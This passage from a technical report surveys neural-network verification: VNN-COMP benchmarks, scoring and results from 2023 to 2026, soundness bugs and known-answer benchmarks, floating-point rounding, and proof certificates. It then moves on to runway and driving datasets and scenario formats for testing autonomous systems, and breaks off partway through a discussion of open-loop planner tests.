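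VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages. It also allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve more than one network. The organisers eased the transition by having every main-track benchmark supply both 1.0 and 2.0 versions, and tools used 1.0 when they could not handle something in 2.0. Four benchmarks in a secondary track came only in 2.0. One of these tests monotonicity in ACAS Xu, meaning whether an output always moves in the expected direction as an input changes. The tools found counterexamples in all 50 of its instances.

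Anyone may propose a benchmark. VNN-COMP asks proposers for the networks, the properties, and a program that generates instances from a random seed, so that teams can practise on similar problems without seeing the final ones. The teams that enter tools then vote on the proposals. A benchmark with votes from at least half of the teams goes into the regular track, and any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245.

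The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented cloud machines. Each team chooses one of three machine types that cost about the same: one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card, and two with fewer cores and a graphics card. Matching the machines on cost makes sense because a buyer cares what a proof costs, not what kind of chip produced it, but it means that the contest compares combinations of software and hardware. Two of the seven tools ran on machines with graphics cards in 2023, and ten of the 13 did by 2026.

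The time limits for all the instances in a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, or 21,600 seconds. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds. That limit is based on the number of instances rather than on what an engineer needs or what the tools can do. The organisers don't apply the six-hour cap strictly, since two of the regular benchmarks in 2026 had total limits of 11.5 and 15 hours.

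A tool that used its full time allowance on the regular track would still take 132 hours to run. To reduce the load, the organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers before submitting them.

### How the scoring works

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and giving no answer scores zero. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool finishes in time.

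Suppose a tool is unsure and believes that its answer is right with probability p. Its expected gain from answering is

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

which is positive only when p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. Below that, the tool does better to say nothing.

The penalty discourages wild guesses, but tools that cannot prove anything can still compete. SobolBox tests a large number of sample inputs and, if none of them breaks the property, may report that the property holds. Its developer states that such a report is not a proof. In 2026, 204 of these reports stood and the tool gave only two wrong answers, which puts it far above the break-even point. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox scored 84.4 out of 100 and n2v scored 63.4, though an assurance engineer would probably prefer n2v because it calculates proofs.

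Next, the organisers convert points into benchmark scores. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets 100, the others get scores in proportion to their points, and each tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores. This stops benchmarks with many instances from dominating, but it makes some instances count far more than others. A benchmark on controller safety has 12 instances and one on classifying sentences has 1,080, so each instance of the first counts 90 times as much.

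A tool's published score on a benchmark also cannot fall below zero, however many points it loses there. If a team expects its tool to solve nothing on a benchmark, guessing therefore risks the tool's reputation but not its total score. Counting negative scores towards the total would remove this loophole, but one serious bug could then cancel all the points a tool earned on other benchmarks that year.

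Disagreements are a harder problem, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample through the network to check whether it breaks the property. If nobody finds a counterexample, the claimed proof stands. On a benchmark of small vision transformers (a type of image network), a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the contest's overall winner reported 123. The proposers had already removed any picture for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" might have scored just as well. The scoring rules provide no way to check whether ACT proved all 200, though it may well have.

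### The results from 2023 to 2026

This table shows the regular track in 2026, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved (of 3,373) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
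| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, solved 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, was close behind.

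The "wrong answers" column also counts counterexamples that were missing or unusable. Agate's 955 are largely due to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, including 86 on the sentence benchmark. It solved 963 of that benchmark's 1,080 instances, but the wrong answers took its score there below zero. If it had given no answer on those 86 instances, it would have earned another 89 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

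In 2024, a formatting problem changed the ranking even more. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, placed NeuralSAT last with a score of 0, but noted that the scripts had penalised some of its correct answers for being in an unexpected format. NeuralSAT came second the next year, so anyone who chose a verifier from the 2024 table would have rejected one of the best tools available.

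α,β-CROWN won in all four years, but the runner-up got closer each time:

| Year | Ranked tools | Regular benchmarks | Winner's score | Runner-up | Runner-up's score | Runner-up as share of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | 930.9 | Marabou | 594.1 | 64% |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 | 1,200.0 | PyRAT | 1,000.8 | 83% |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 | 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 91% |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 | 2,344.0 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 97% |

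The 2025 row is the least certain. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports two sets of results because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The row uses the stricter rule for accepting counterexamples. Under the looser rule, the runner-up's share falls to 85%.

Each of these scores is relative to the best tool of its year, so they don't measure how much verifiers have improved. The perfect 1,200 in 2024 means no rival beat α,β-CROWN on any benchmark, but the tool could still have left many instances unsolved. In 2026 it scored 100 on a benchmark of hard image classifiers by solving 38 of 60 instances.

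### ACAS Xu from days to seconds

ACAS Xu is a better guide to progress because its 186 instances have stayed the same. In 2017 the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. By 2023 nnenum could solve every instance within the 116-second limit. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all did so, usually in a few seconds per instance.

The 2023 result helps to show how much of this improvement came from better algorithms and how much from faster computers, because nnenum ran on the machine with no graphics card. For an instance that took two days (172,800 seconds) in 2017, a time of 116 seconds is a speed-up of at least 1,490 times. If the original run used one core, then using 64 cores could account for a factor of 64 at most, and cores that were twice as fast for another factor of two. The remaining factor of nearly 12 has to come from better algorithms. The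 true figure is probably higher, since programs rarely make perfect use of 64 cores.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, solved 95 of the instances in 2023 and 177 in 2026, even though it had moved to a machine with half as many processor cores. The new machine has a graphics card, but NNV uses it only for a statistical method designed for larger networks, so faster hardware is unlikely to explain the improvement. Better algorithms explain only part of it. The NNV team has also adapted its approach to each benchmark, whereas in 2023 it used the same approach for all of them.

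The published results for the leading tools are not enough to separate the two causes. One of the hardest ACAS Xu instances took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds with a graphics card in 2026, and nnenum 67 seconds without one. The organisers could find out how much of that difference is due to the hardware by running a few tools on both types of machine. They could also run an old version of a tool on today's machines. The reports already give a link to the submitted code, and often the exact version, so this would take fairly little work, at least while the old code still runs.

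A tool's results can also get worse over time. nnenum solved all 186 instances in 2023, but in 2026 a new version solved 183 and got one wrong. The organisers had tightened the rules for counterexamples by then, so the new code may not be the only cause.

### Networks that steer something

VNN-COMP mostly checks what a network does with one input. When an aircraft follows ACAS Xu's advice, it moves to a new position, which changes the next input, so sensible advice at each step does not guarantee a safe flight.

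ARCH-COMP, another yearly competition, covers systems that change continuously over time and has a category for neural network controllers. Its problems include a car's cruise control, pendulums, and a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. A tool receives the network and the equations of motion. It must show that, from every allowed starting point, the system stays out of a forbidden region for a stated time.

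Errors build up much faster in this setting. Take a cart at position x, somewhere between −1 and 1, with a controller that halves its distance from zero at each step:

new x = x − 0.5 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

After ten steps the cart is within 0.001 of zero. But simple interval bounds ignore that the correction depends on x. They allow any correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new position could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps the verifier would report a position anywhere between about −58 and 58. Tools for closed-loop problems have to track how the position and the correction depend on each other, both inside the network and in the physics.

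Only a few tools entered this category each year from 2024 to 2026. Entering is hard because a team needs methods for differential equations as well as for networks. CORA and NNV handle both, but most VNN-COMP tools handle only networks. ARCH-COMP doesn't rank its entrants, which makes sense with so few. The small field also makes it less likely that a disagreement between tools will reveal a mistake in one of them.

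Some VNN-COMP benchmarks get closer to control problems by building the physics into the network. One concerns the stability of a small drone. Its designers trained a second network to imitate the drone's motion in two dimensions and joined it to the controller, so that ordinary verifiers could check the combination. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool completed any proofs. These proofs apply only to the imitation, so an assurance case would also need a limit on how far the real drone's motion can differ from it.

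This seems a reasonable way to attract more tools to control problems, provided the benchmark includes the size of that difference. ARCH-COMP's original problems would still be needed to check whether the shortcut works.

### Small networks and tiny disturbances

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks use small or simplified networks, so solving 94% of the instances does not mean a tool can verify 94% of the networks that engineers use. ACAS Xu has about 13,000 parameters. The vision transformers have at most 76,000, because their proposers removed layers to make verification possible. These two networks classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test pictures correctly, far fewer than the best model in Recht and colleagues' study. The object detection benchmark uses a reduced version of a well-known detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels.

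The contest includes larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of that classifier's instances, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. How much the input may vary affects the difficulty of an instance as much as the size of the network does.

For example, an indoor robotics benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. Its proposers describe a movement of, for instance, one hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 instances, which is a mathematical achievement, but a moving robot's camera shakes by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

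No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances, which used larger images and networks with an unusual design. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open.

Several benchmarks have become too easy. Nine of the 13 tools solved every instance of the aircraft taxiing benchmark, including SobolBox, which can only sample. On a benchmark of malware detectors, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances without splitting. Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find cases like this. An organiser can do the same with little effort by running a basic tool on every proposed benchmark and retiring those where it solves nearly every instance.

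### Who chooses the problems

The people who enter VNN-COMP also propose most of its benchmarks and vote on which ones count, and several of them organise the contest. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. Readers might naturally suspect that the winner picked problems to suit itself.

The scores don't straightforwardly support this. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the 17 benchmarks that other people proposed and lost points only on the seven from its own team, where Vibecheck narrowly beat it, 646.1 to 643.9.

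PyRAT, which came third, by contrast averaged 84 on the 17 benchmarks from other proposers but only 54 on the seven from the α,β-CROWN team. Those seven may simply be harder, but they also consist largely of the kinds of network that the α,β-CROWN team studies, so a rival with other interests has to work on those networks too or lose points. This is similar to the narrowing that Koch and Peterson described in machine learning.

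Voting can also exclude problems that no current tool can handle. A team gains nothing by voting for a benchmark on which it will score zero, even if aircraft makers badly need the answer. The extended track helps because a single vote admits a benchmark, but only six tools received scores there in 2026. A modest change would be to reserve a few places in the regular track for problems chosen by regulators or manufacturers. Such companies are evidently willing to take part, since Collins Aerospace has already supplied a benchmark on predicting when aircraft parts will wear out.

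### Tuning and comparisons between years

Teams can configure their tools differently for each benchmark. The random seeds prevent them from tuning to the exact instances in most cases, but not in ACAS Xu, whose 186 instances have been public for years. An engineer who downloads the winning tool for a new sonar network won't have its developers there to adjust it, so the contest results are closer to what an expert could achieve than to what a newcomer should expect. SuperSimple, which needs little expertise, solved 46% of the regular instances. A newcomer's success rate on similar problems would probably fall between that and the winner's 94%.

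NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, and it still came fourth. The organisers could test such claims by adding a few benchmarks that nobody sees until the tools have been submitted.

The changing problem set is harder to deal with. The regular track grew from 10 benchmarks in 2023 to 24 in 2026, and even a benchmark that keeps its name can change. The organisers draw new instances for the Collins Aerospace benchmark each year. In 2023, the property held in 35 instances and failed in 27, compared with 45 and 17 in 2026. A tool's success rate on this benchmark might therefore rise from one year to the next because the tool improved or because the draw was easier.

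All four reports from 2023 to 2026 suggest the same remedy, a set of scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. It still hasn't been adopted, probably because new benchmarks bring new papers and participants, while keeping an old set running is a chore for volunteers.

A workable version could use only a few hundred fixed instances of widely varying difficulty, including many that no tool can solve yet. The organisers could report the number solved each year next to the rankings. As with image benchmarks, they could also run the previous winner, unchanged, on each year's new problems. If the previous and current winners ran on the same machine, any difference in the number solved would be due to the software.

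## Checking that the verification tools are themselves correct

VNN-COMP's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple test for a proof.

Reporting a false property as proved is the worst mistake a verifier can make. A false counterexample might waste an engineer's afternoon, but running the network on that input shows that nothing goes wrong. After a false proof, nobody has a reason to look again, and the engineer may skip tests that would have found the fault. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property.

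Ordinary benchmarks rarely catch unsound verifiers, because nobody knows the right answers to the hard instances, which matter most to a new tool's reputation. When a verifier is wrong about an easy instance, another tool usually finds a counterexample that exposes the error.

This caused trouble in the 2023 competition. No participant found a counterexample to any instance in a benchmark of small vision transformers, and the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. ACT's 200 claimed proofs in 2026 were on the same benchmark, whose proposers now warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

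### Hiding counterexamples in a network

One remedy is to write test problems whose answers the organisers already know. Zhou and colleagues do this by training networks to fail on particular inputs.

Zhou and colleagues trained each network to sort random points into two classes. For ten of the points, they picked a nearby input, within the disturbance that the property allows, and trained the network to misclassify it. A counterexample that was easy to find would not test a verifier's proof method, since most tools run a quick search before they attempt a proof. They therefore also trained the network to hide these counterexamples from the usual search algorithms. The two aims conflict, because correcting the network on one input tends to undo its training on another. To deal with this, they trained on the last 300 disturbances found for each point. When they used only the latest one, no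 planted counterexample stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks, and discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found. The final version, published in December 2025, has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

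The benchmark exposed false proofs from three of the four verifiers tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each block of numbers with its average. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools reported all nine properties as proved in one of their two modes. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to calculate bounds. The library treated the step from one block to the next as always equal to the block's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it wasn't. The developers have fixed the bug.

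The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers, and of all ten false properties of a network that used tanh, a smooth function. Marabou's developers suspect that the fault lies in its connection to an outside optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version reported no false proofs, although it no longer supported vision transformers.

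The pooling bug is the more worrying case for anyone who checks one verifier against another, because agreement between verifiers is much weaker evidence when they share core code. An engineer who ran both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have seen two leading tools agree on a false proof. SuperSimple, the basic tool in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

A clean result on SoundnessBench is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. PyRAT made no false claims, but it reached no verdict on any of the 186 false properties it could read, so it found none of their hidden counterexamples. A program that never reaches a verdict would have a similar record on those properties.

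Zhou and colleagues also deliberately broke two verifiers to test what the benchmark would catch. In one test, the verifier discarded a random share of its subproblems after every split. On the four networks tested, no false proof appeared until the share reached 38% to 45%. This is probably because each split turns one subproblem into two. A verifier that discards a third of them still has 1.33 times as many as before the split, so the list keeps growing until time runs out. A serious bug can therefore go undetected because the verifier times out, and a soundness benchmark needs some false properties on which a broken verifier would finish.

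It also matters that the expected answers stay secret. VNN-COMP adopted a version of SoundnessBench, but Kaulen and colleagues stated in their published 2025 description that every instance had a counterexample. A team that read this could have stopped its tool from reporting proofs on that benchmark. The 2026 description omits the statement.

### Building networks from logic and algebra

SAT ReLU, a benchmark that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed for VNN-COMP, consists of 100 logic formulas, each rewritten as a network with one hidden layer. Each formula has between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of the variables makes every clause true, and the other 50 are unsatisfiable.

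A single neuron can detect a broken clause. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break "a or b or not c", and 0 for every other assignment. Subtracting all such neurons from 1 gives an output that equals 1 only if every clause holds. A network also accepts inputs like 0.5, so a second output has to rule those out. For each variable x between 0 and 1, the expression

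ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere in between. The verifier has to find an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is zero, and such an input exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

Half of the SAT ReLU instances have counterexamples and half do not, so the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and missed counterexamples. But its networks contain only ordinary ReLU layers, so it could not have revealed the pooling bug.

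The newest approach works from properties that must be true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, give nine recipes for networks that keep their answer under every allowed disturbance. One uses pairs of neurons that can't both switch off. For x between −1 and 1, take

ReLU(0.1 + x) and ReLU(0.1 − x)

The two expressions in brackets always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds that either could be zero, so it wrongly allows both to be zero at once. Adding more pairs makes the proof harder without changing the answer.

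Five verifiers attempted 225 of these instances. α,β-CROWN got 193 right and nnenum 105, partly because nnenum couldn't read several kinds of network. Several tools reported counterexamples that cannot exist, mostly because their numerical tolerances were too loose. In one method of generating instances, Troxell and colleagues calculated the smallest disturbance that would change the network's answer and set the limit at 99.9% of it. This margin was small enough to cause errors in a number of the tools.

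These 225 instances can't expose a false proof, because a program that always answered "holds" would get full marks on them. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof by setting the limit just past the point where the property fails. To prove that a classifier with ten labels keeps the correct one, a verifier has to rule out the other nine. One popular verifier, which they do not name, could return only the result for the last label it checked, so it might report that the property held when the third label could win but the last could not. Its developers have corrected the error.

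Some labels are more certain than others. The labels for the 22 instances with polynomial networks rely on a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss a failure. Another 31 rely on an optimisation program to find the breaking point, and such programs usually round their numbers too. The other 172 follow from algebra that a reader can check by hand.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

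Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. But the computer in a vehicle stores each value in a fixed number of bits, often 32, and rounds after every operation.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with a function called SoftSign:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

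In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x, but a proof of this does not hold for a program that uses 32-bit arithmetic. In such a program, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Just above 16, the available 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds up when it adds 1 to the second input. Dividing by this slightly larger number lowers the result.

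Errors this small matter only when a network is close to changing its answer, but people often use verifiers to check exactly those cases. Rounding also depends on the order of additions, so the same network can give different outputs on different chips or with different software. Manino and colleagues write that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce.

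The verifier also introduces its own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that its calculations account for these errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. This doesn't establish how the deployed network rounds, though, and the ONNX files that VNN-COMP uses don't contain enough detail to determine that.

An alternative is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 examples of neural network code in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and tried eight general software verifiers on them. They knew the right answers in advance, some from how they had built the examples and others from exhaustive testing. Exhaustive testing is practical for a function of one 32-bit number because there are only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

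On average, the tools got 11% of the examples right and 3% wrong, and gave no verdict on the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tools improved sharply after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, which suggests that they had struggled partly because nobody had been testing them on this kind of code. Engineers still have to choose between tools that handle a whole network but ignore its rounding and tools that model the rounding but can't handle a whole network.

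### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated input limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this tolerance changes the problem being checked. A property may hold for every input within the limits but fail for one just outside them, in which case a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

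In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input through the network with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software, on an ordinary processor, and ignore whatever output the tool reported. There are then two ways to earn full points:

- If the calculated output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets the penalty for a wrong answer.
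- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against rival tools that claimed a proof.

Suppose a property fails when the output is zero or less. One tool submits an input as a counterexample, for which the organisers calculate an output of 0.00006, and another tool claims a proof. Both get 10 points, although one of them must be wrong about the exact network. This seems fair to the teams, since nobody can tell which tool's result is wrong because of rounding. But it doesn't tell an engineer whether the property holds.

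The reference calculation also rounds, so a different version of the software could move a borderline case from one group to the other. The processor also varies somewhat between teams, because the organisers use the type of machine each team chose. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes verdicts reproducible, but that the meaning of borderline cases still depends on the software.

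The rule also doesn't address false proofs that no rival refutes. The organisers say they will look into scoring tools against known answers where these exist. This would at least allow SAT ReLU to be used as Manino intended.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Problems with known answers test a verifier on other people's networks, while a proof certificate supports one particular result. The verifier records a proof of that result, and a much simpler program, the checker, confirms it. If the checker is correct, a result it confirms can be trusted even if the verifier has bugs.

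The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to show a whole certificate:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The property is that y = a + b never exceeds 1.5, where a and b are the outputs of the two neurons. Suppose the property fails, so y is more than 1.5.

1. The certificate splits the problem at x = 0. The checker confirms that the two halves cover every allowed input.
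2. In the half where x is positive or zero, a = x and b = 0. The equations are y − a − b = 0 and a − x = 0.
3. The certificate supplies a multiplier for each equation, in this case 1 and 1. The checker multiplies and adds, which gives y − b − x = 0.
4. The checker works out how small the left side can be. Since y is more than 1.5, b is 0 and x is at most 1, it has to be more than 0.5. It can't also equal zero, so no failure exists in this half.
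5. In the other half, a = 0 and b = −x, and the same multipliers give y − a + x = 0. The left side is again more than 0.5, which completes the proof.

The split and the multipliers can be checked with arithmetic alone, even though finding them can take a long search. The Farkas lemma, a result from the theory of linear equations, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a fully split case has no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) applied the lemma to the verifier Marabou. If rounding has led Marabou to a false proof, the check fails at the faulty case and warns the user.

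*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the first checker was part of Marabou. That checker also used rounded numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a separate one, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a system for proving things about programs, so they could prove that whenever their checker accepts a certificate, the stated equations have no solution. Their checker also uses exact arithmetic. On two benchmarks, it took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. If those took ten minutes, the new checker would add about three quarters of an hour, which is a short wait for a component that will fly for years.

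Proof size is the harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If a proof has to split on 30 neurons in every combination, it has about a billion cases, each with its own multipliers. A better proof format is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general, because short certificates for every true property would imply that NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect.

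Trimming proofs still helps in practice. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier learned but didn't need. The best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time. When every extra split doubles the proof, even an 82% reduction offsets the growth from only two or three more splits.

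A certificate proves a result only for the network and property given to the checker. NeuralSAT's 35 wrong answers in 2023 came from misreading the property, and a checker given the same misread property would have accepted a valid certificate for it. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces this risk by defining a network once, in the proof system Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it. Outside solvers can do the search, and Lean checks the certificates they produce.

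### What other competitions demand

The main track of the yearly SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic formulas, now requires a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and a separate program checks the proof. This works well because the solvers learn new clauses as they search, and recording those clauses in order gives most of the proof.

SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, accepts less than a complete proof. A tool that reports a bug supplies a witness describing a route through the program to the error. A tool that reports a program correct supplies a witness listing facts that hold at certain points in the program, and a second verifier tries to rebuild the proof from them. The second verifier may fail to rebuild it or have bugs of its own, but the witness can be short. SV-COMP also has the expected answers, and has long deducted 32 points for a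 false proof and 16 for a false alarm. VNN-COMP deducts the same amount for either error. Since 2026, SV-COMP has included the neural network code from Manino and colleagues.

Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal. Marabou, the source of much of the work on certificates, didn't enter in 2026, and the tools ranked near the top rely on fast bound calculations on graphics cards. Something like SV-COMP's witnesses looks like a more realistic first step for those tools. A tool could save its list of splits and the straight lines it used for each neuron, and a slower checker could recalculate the bounds with careful rounding. The organisers could begin with benchmarks that need few splits and award a small bonus for each proof that the checker confirms.

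### Using a verifier's answer in an assurance case

Suppose the builder of the underwater vehicle gives a regulator a set of verification results for its sonar network.

A counterexample is the easiest result to use because the builder can run it through the software that will run on the vehicle. If the network mislabels the pipe there, the fault is real even if the verifier has bugs. If the fault appears only in the verifier's own calculation, the network is probably very close to changing its answer on that input, which is still useful to know.

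A "proved" result is good evidence that the property holds for the network in the file, under exact arithmetic. The strength of that evidence depends on details the regulator can ask about. The tool should have passed known-answer tests on the types of layer the network uses, since the pooling bug would have shown up only in tests on pooling layers. A second verifier adds confidence if it doesn't share the first one's library. For a small network, the builder may be able to supply a certificate for someone else to check. None of this replaces formal qualification of the tool where a sector's rules require it.

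To allow for rounding, the builder can try to prove that "pipe" always scores at least 0.01 higher than "seabed", rather than just higher. If rounding on the vehicle's computer can change the gap between the two scores by no more than 0.001, "pipe" will still score higher. The builder would have to establish that limit for the actual software, because a few test runs won't reveal the worst case.

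A timeout is not evidence that a property holds or that it doesn't. But a builder who submits 400 proved properties should report how many others the verifier left undecided, since the network may be closest to failing on those.

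## Building shared driving and robotics datasets and simulated tests

Verifiers can only check properties that someone has formally specified, and nobody has done this for behaviour such as driving sensibly past a school. Developers therefore mostly test whole vehicles on recorded data and in simulators. Building a shared test requires stating where the system should work, collecting and labelling data, describing the events to test, choosing a simulator, scoring the behaviour and licensing the result.

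### Stating the domain and labelling the data

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) is an open dataset for networks that find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It consists mostly of synthetic images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings, and was released with the program that generates the synthetic images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the synthetic part around a stricter operational design domain.

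The new domain is defined precisely enough to program. It covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, within 3 degrees of the centreline. The aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees at the start of the approach but only 10 degrees near the end. The weather is clear and the runway has standard threshold markings. The first version covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

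Bougacha and colleagues built a dataset of runway images from the world's 300 busiest airports, excluding 40 with poor imagery. They planned 30 camera positions for each of about 980 runways and rendered each view in three online globes and two flight simulators. This would have produced about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 passed the quality checks, partly because some camera positions were inside a hillside.

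The team couldn't label the images directly from a public database of the world's runway corners, because its coordinates were usually a few metres out and each tool put the same runway in a slightly different place. To correct the coordinates, the team collected overhead views of the runway ends in each tool, labelled 500 of them by hand, and trained a detector to find the corners in the rest. With corrected coordinates for each tool, a program could label all of that tool's images in minutes. The team also used different airports for training and testing, so a network can't score well by recognising a runway it has already seen.

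Runways just outside the domain caused a scoring problem. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 57% of those just outside it, while one trained on both found 95%. On the strict domain, however, the second detector scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for the first. Much of that gap arose because the scoring counted each runway found outside the domain as a false detection. When the scoring allowed detectors to either report or ignore runways near the edge, both scored about 0.97.

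Detectors trained on pictures from one flight simulator, X-Plane, did well on X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average score. This supports using several simulators, but the new pictures are all synthetic and show clear weather, so a high score doesn't show that a detector will work in rain or with a real camera.

### Describing events in a common format

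A road test needs a sequence of events rather than a single moment like a runway picture. ASAM, an industry standards body, maintains two widely used formats for describing these tests. OpenDRIVE describes the road, including its lanes and junctions, and OpenSCENARIO describes what the traffic does on it.

Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces these levels to PEGASUS, a project on testing automated driving. The table describes a test from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) at each level. The numbers in the last row are invented.

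| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitates in the road |
| Abstract | Rules a program can check: the pedestrian sets off, stops partway across, then continues |
| Logical | Ranges: the pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, with similar ranges for the distance walked and the pause |
| Concrete | One test: the pedestrian sets off after 9 seconds, walks 3 metres and pauses for 2 seconds |

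Other laboratories can use a logical scenario to generate thousands of tests and a concrete one to repeat a particular failure. With either kind, two simulators can read the same file and still differ in tyre grip, camera noise or the behaviour of other drivers. Builders should therefore publish the simulator version and reference-run results with each scenario, so that users can tell whether they are running the same test.

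### The blind planner

In an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, but the path doesn't change the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the path, so its next sensor data depends on where it went.

Open-loop tests are easy to run, and for years researchers ran them on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They usually reported the L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took, averaged over the next three seconds.

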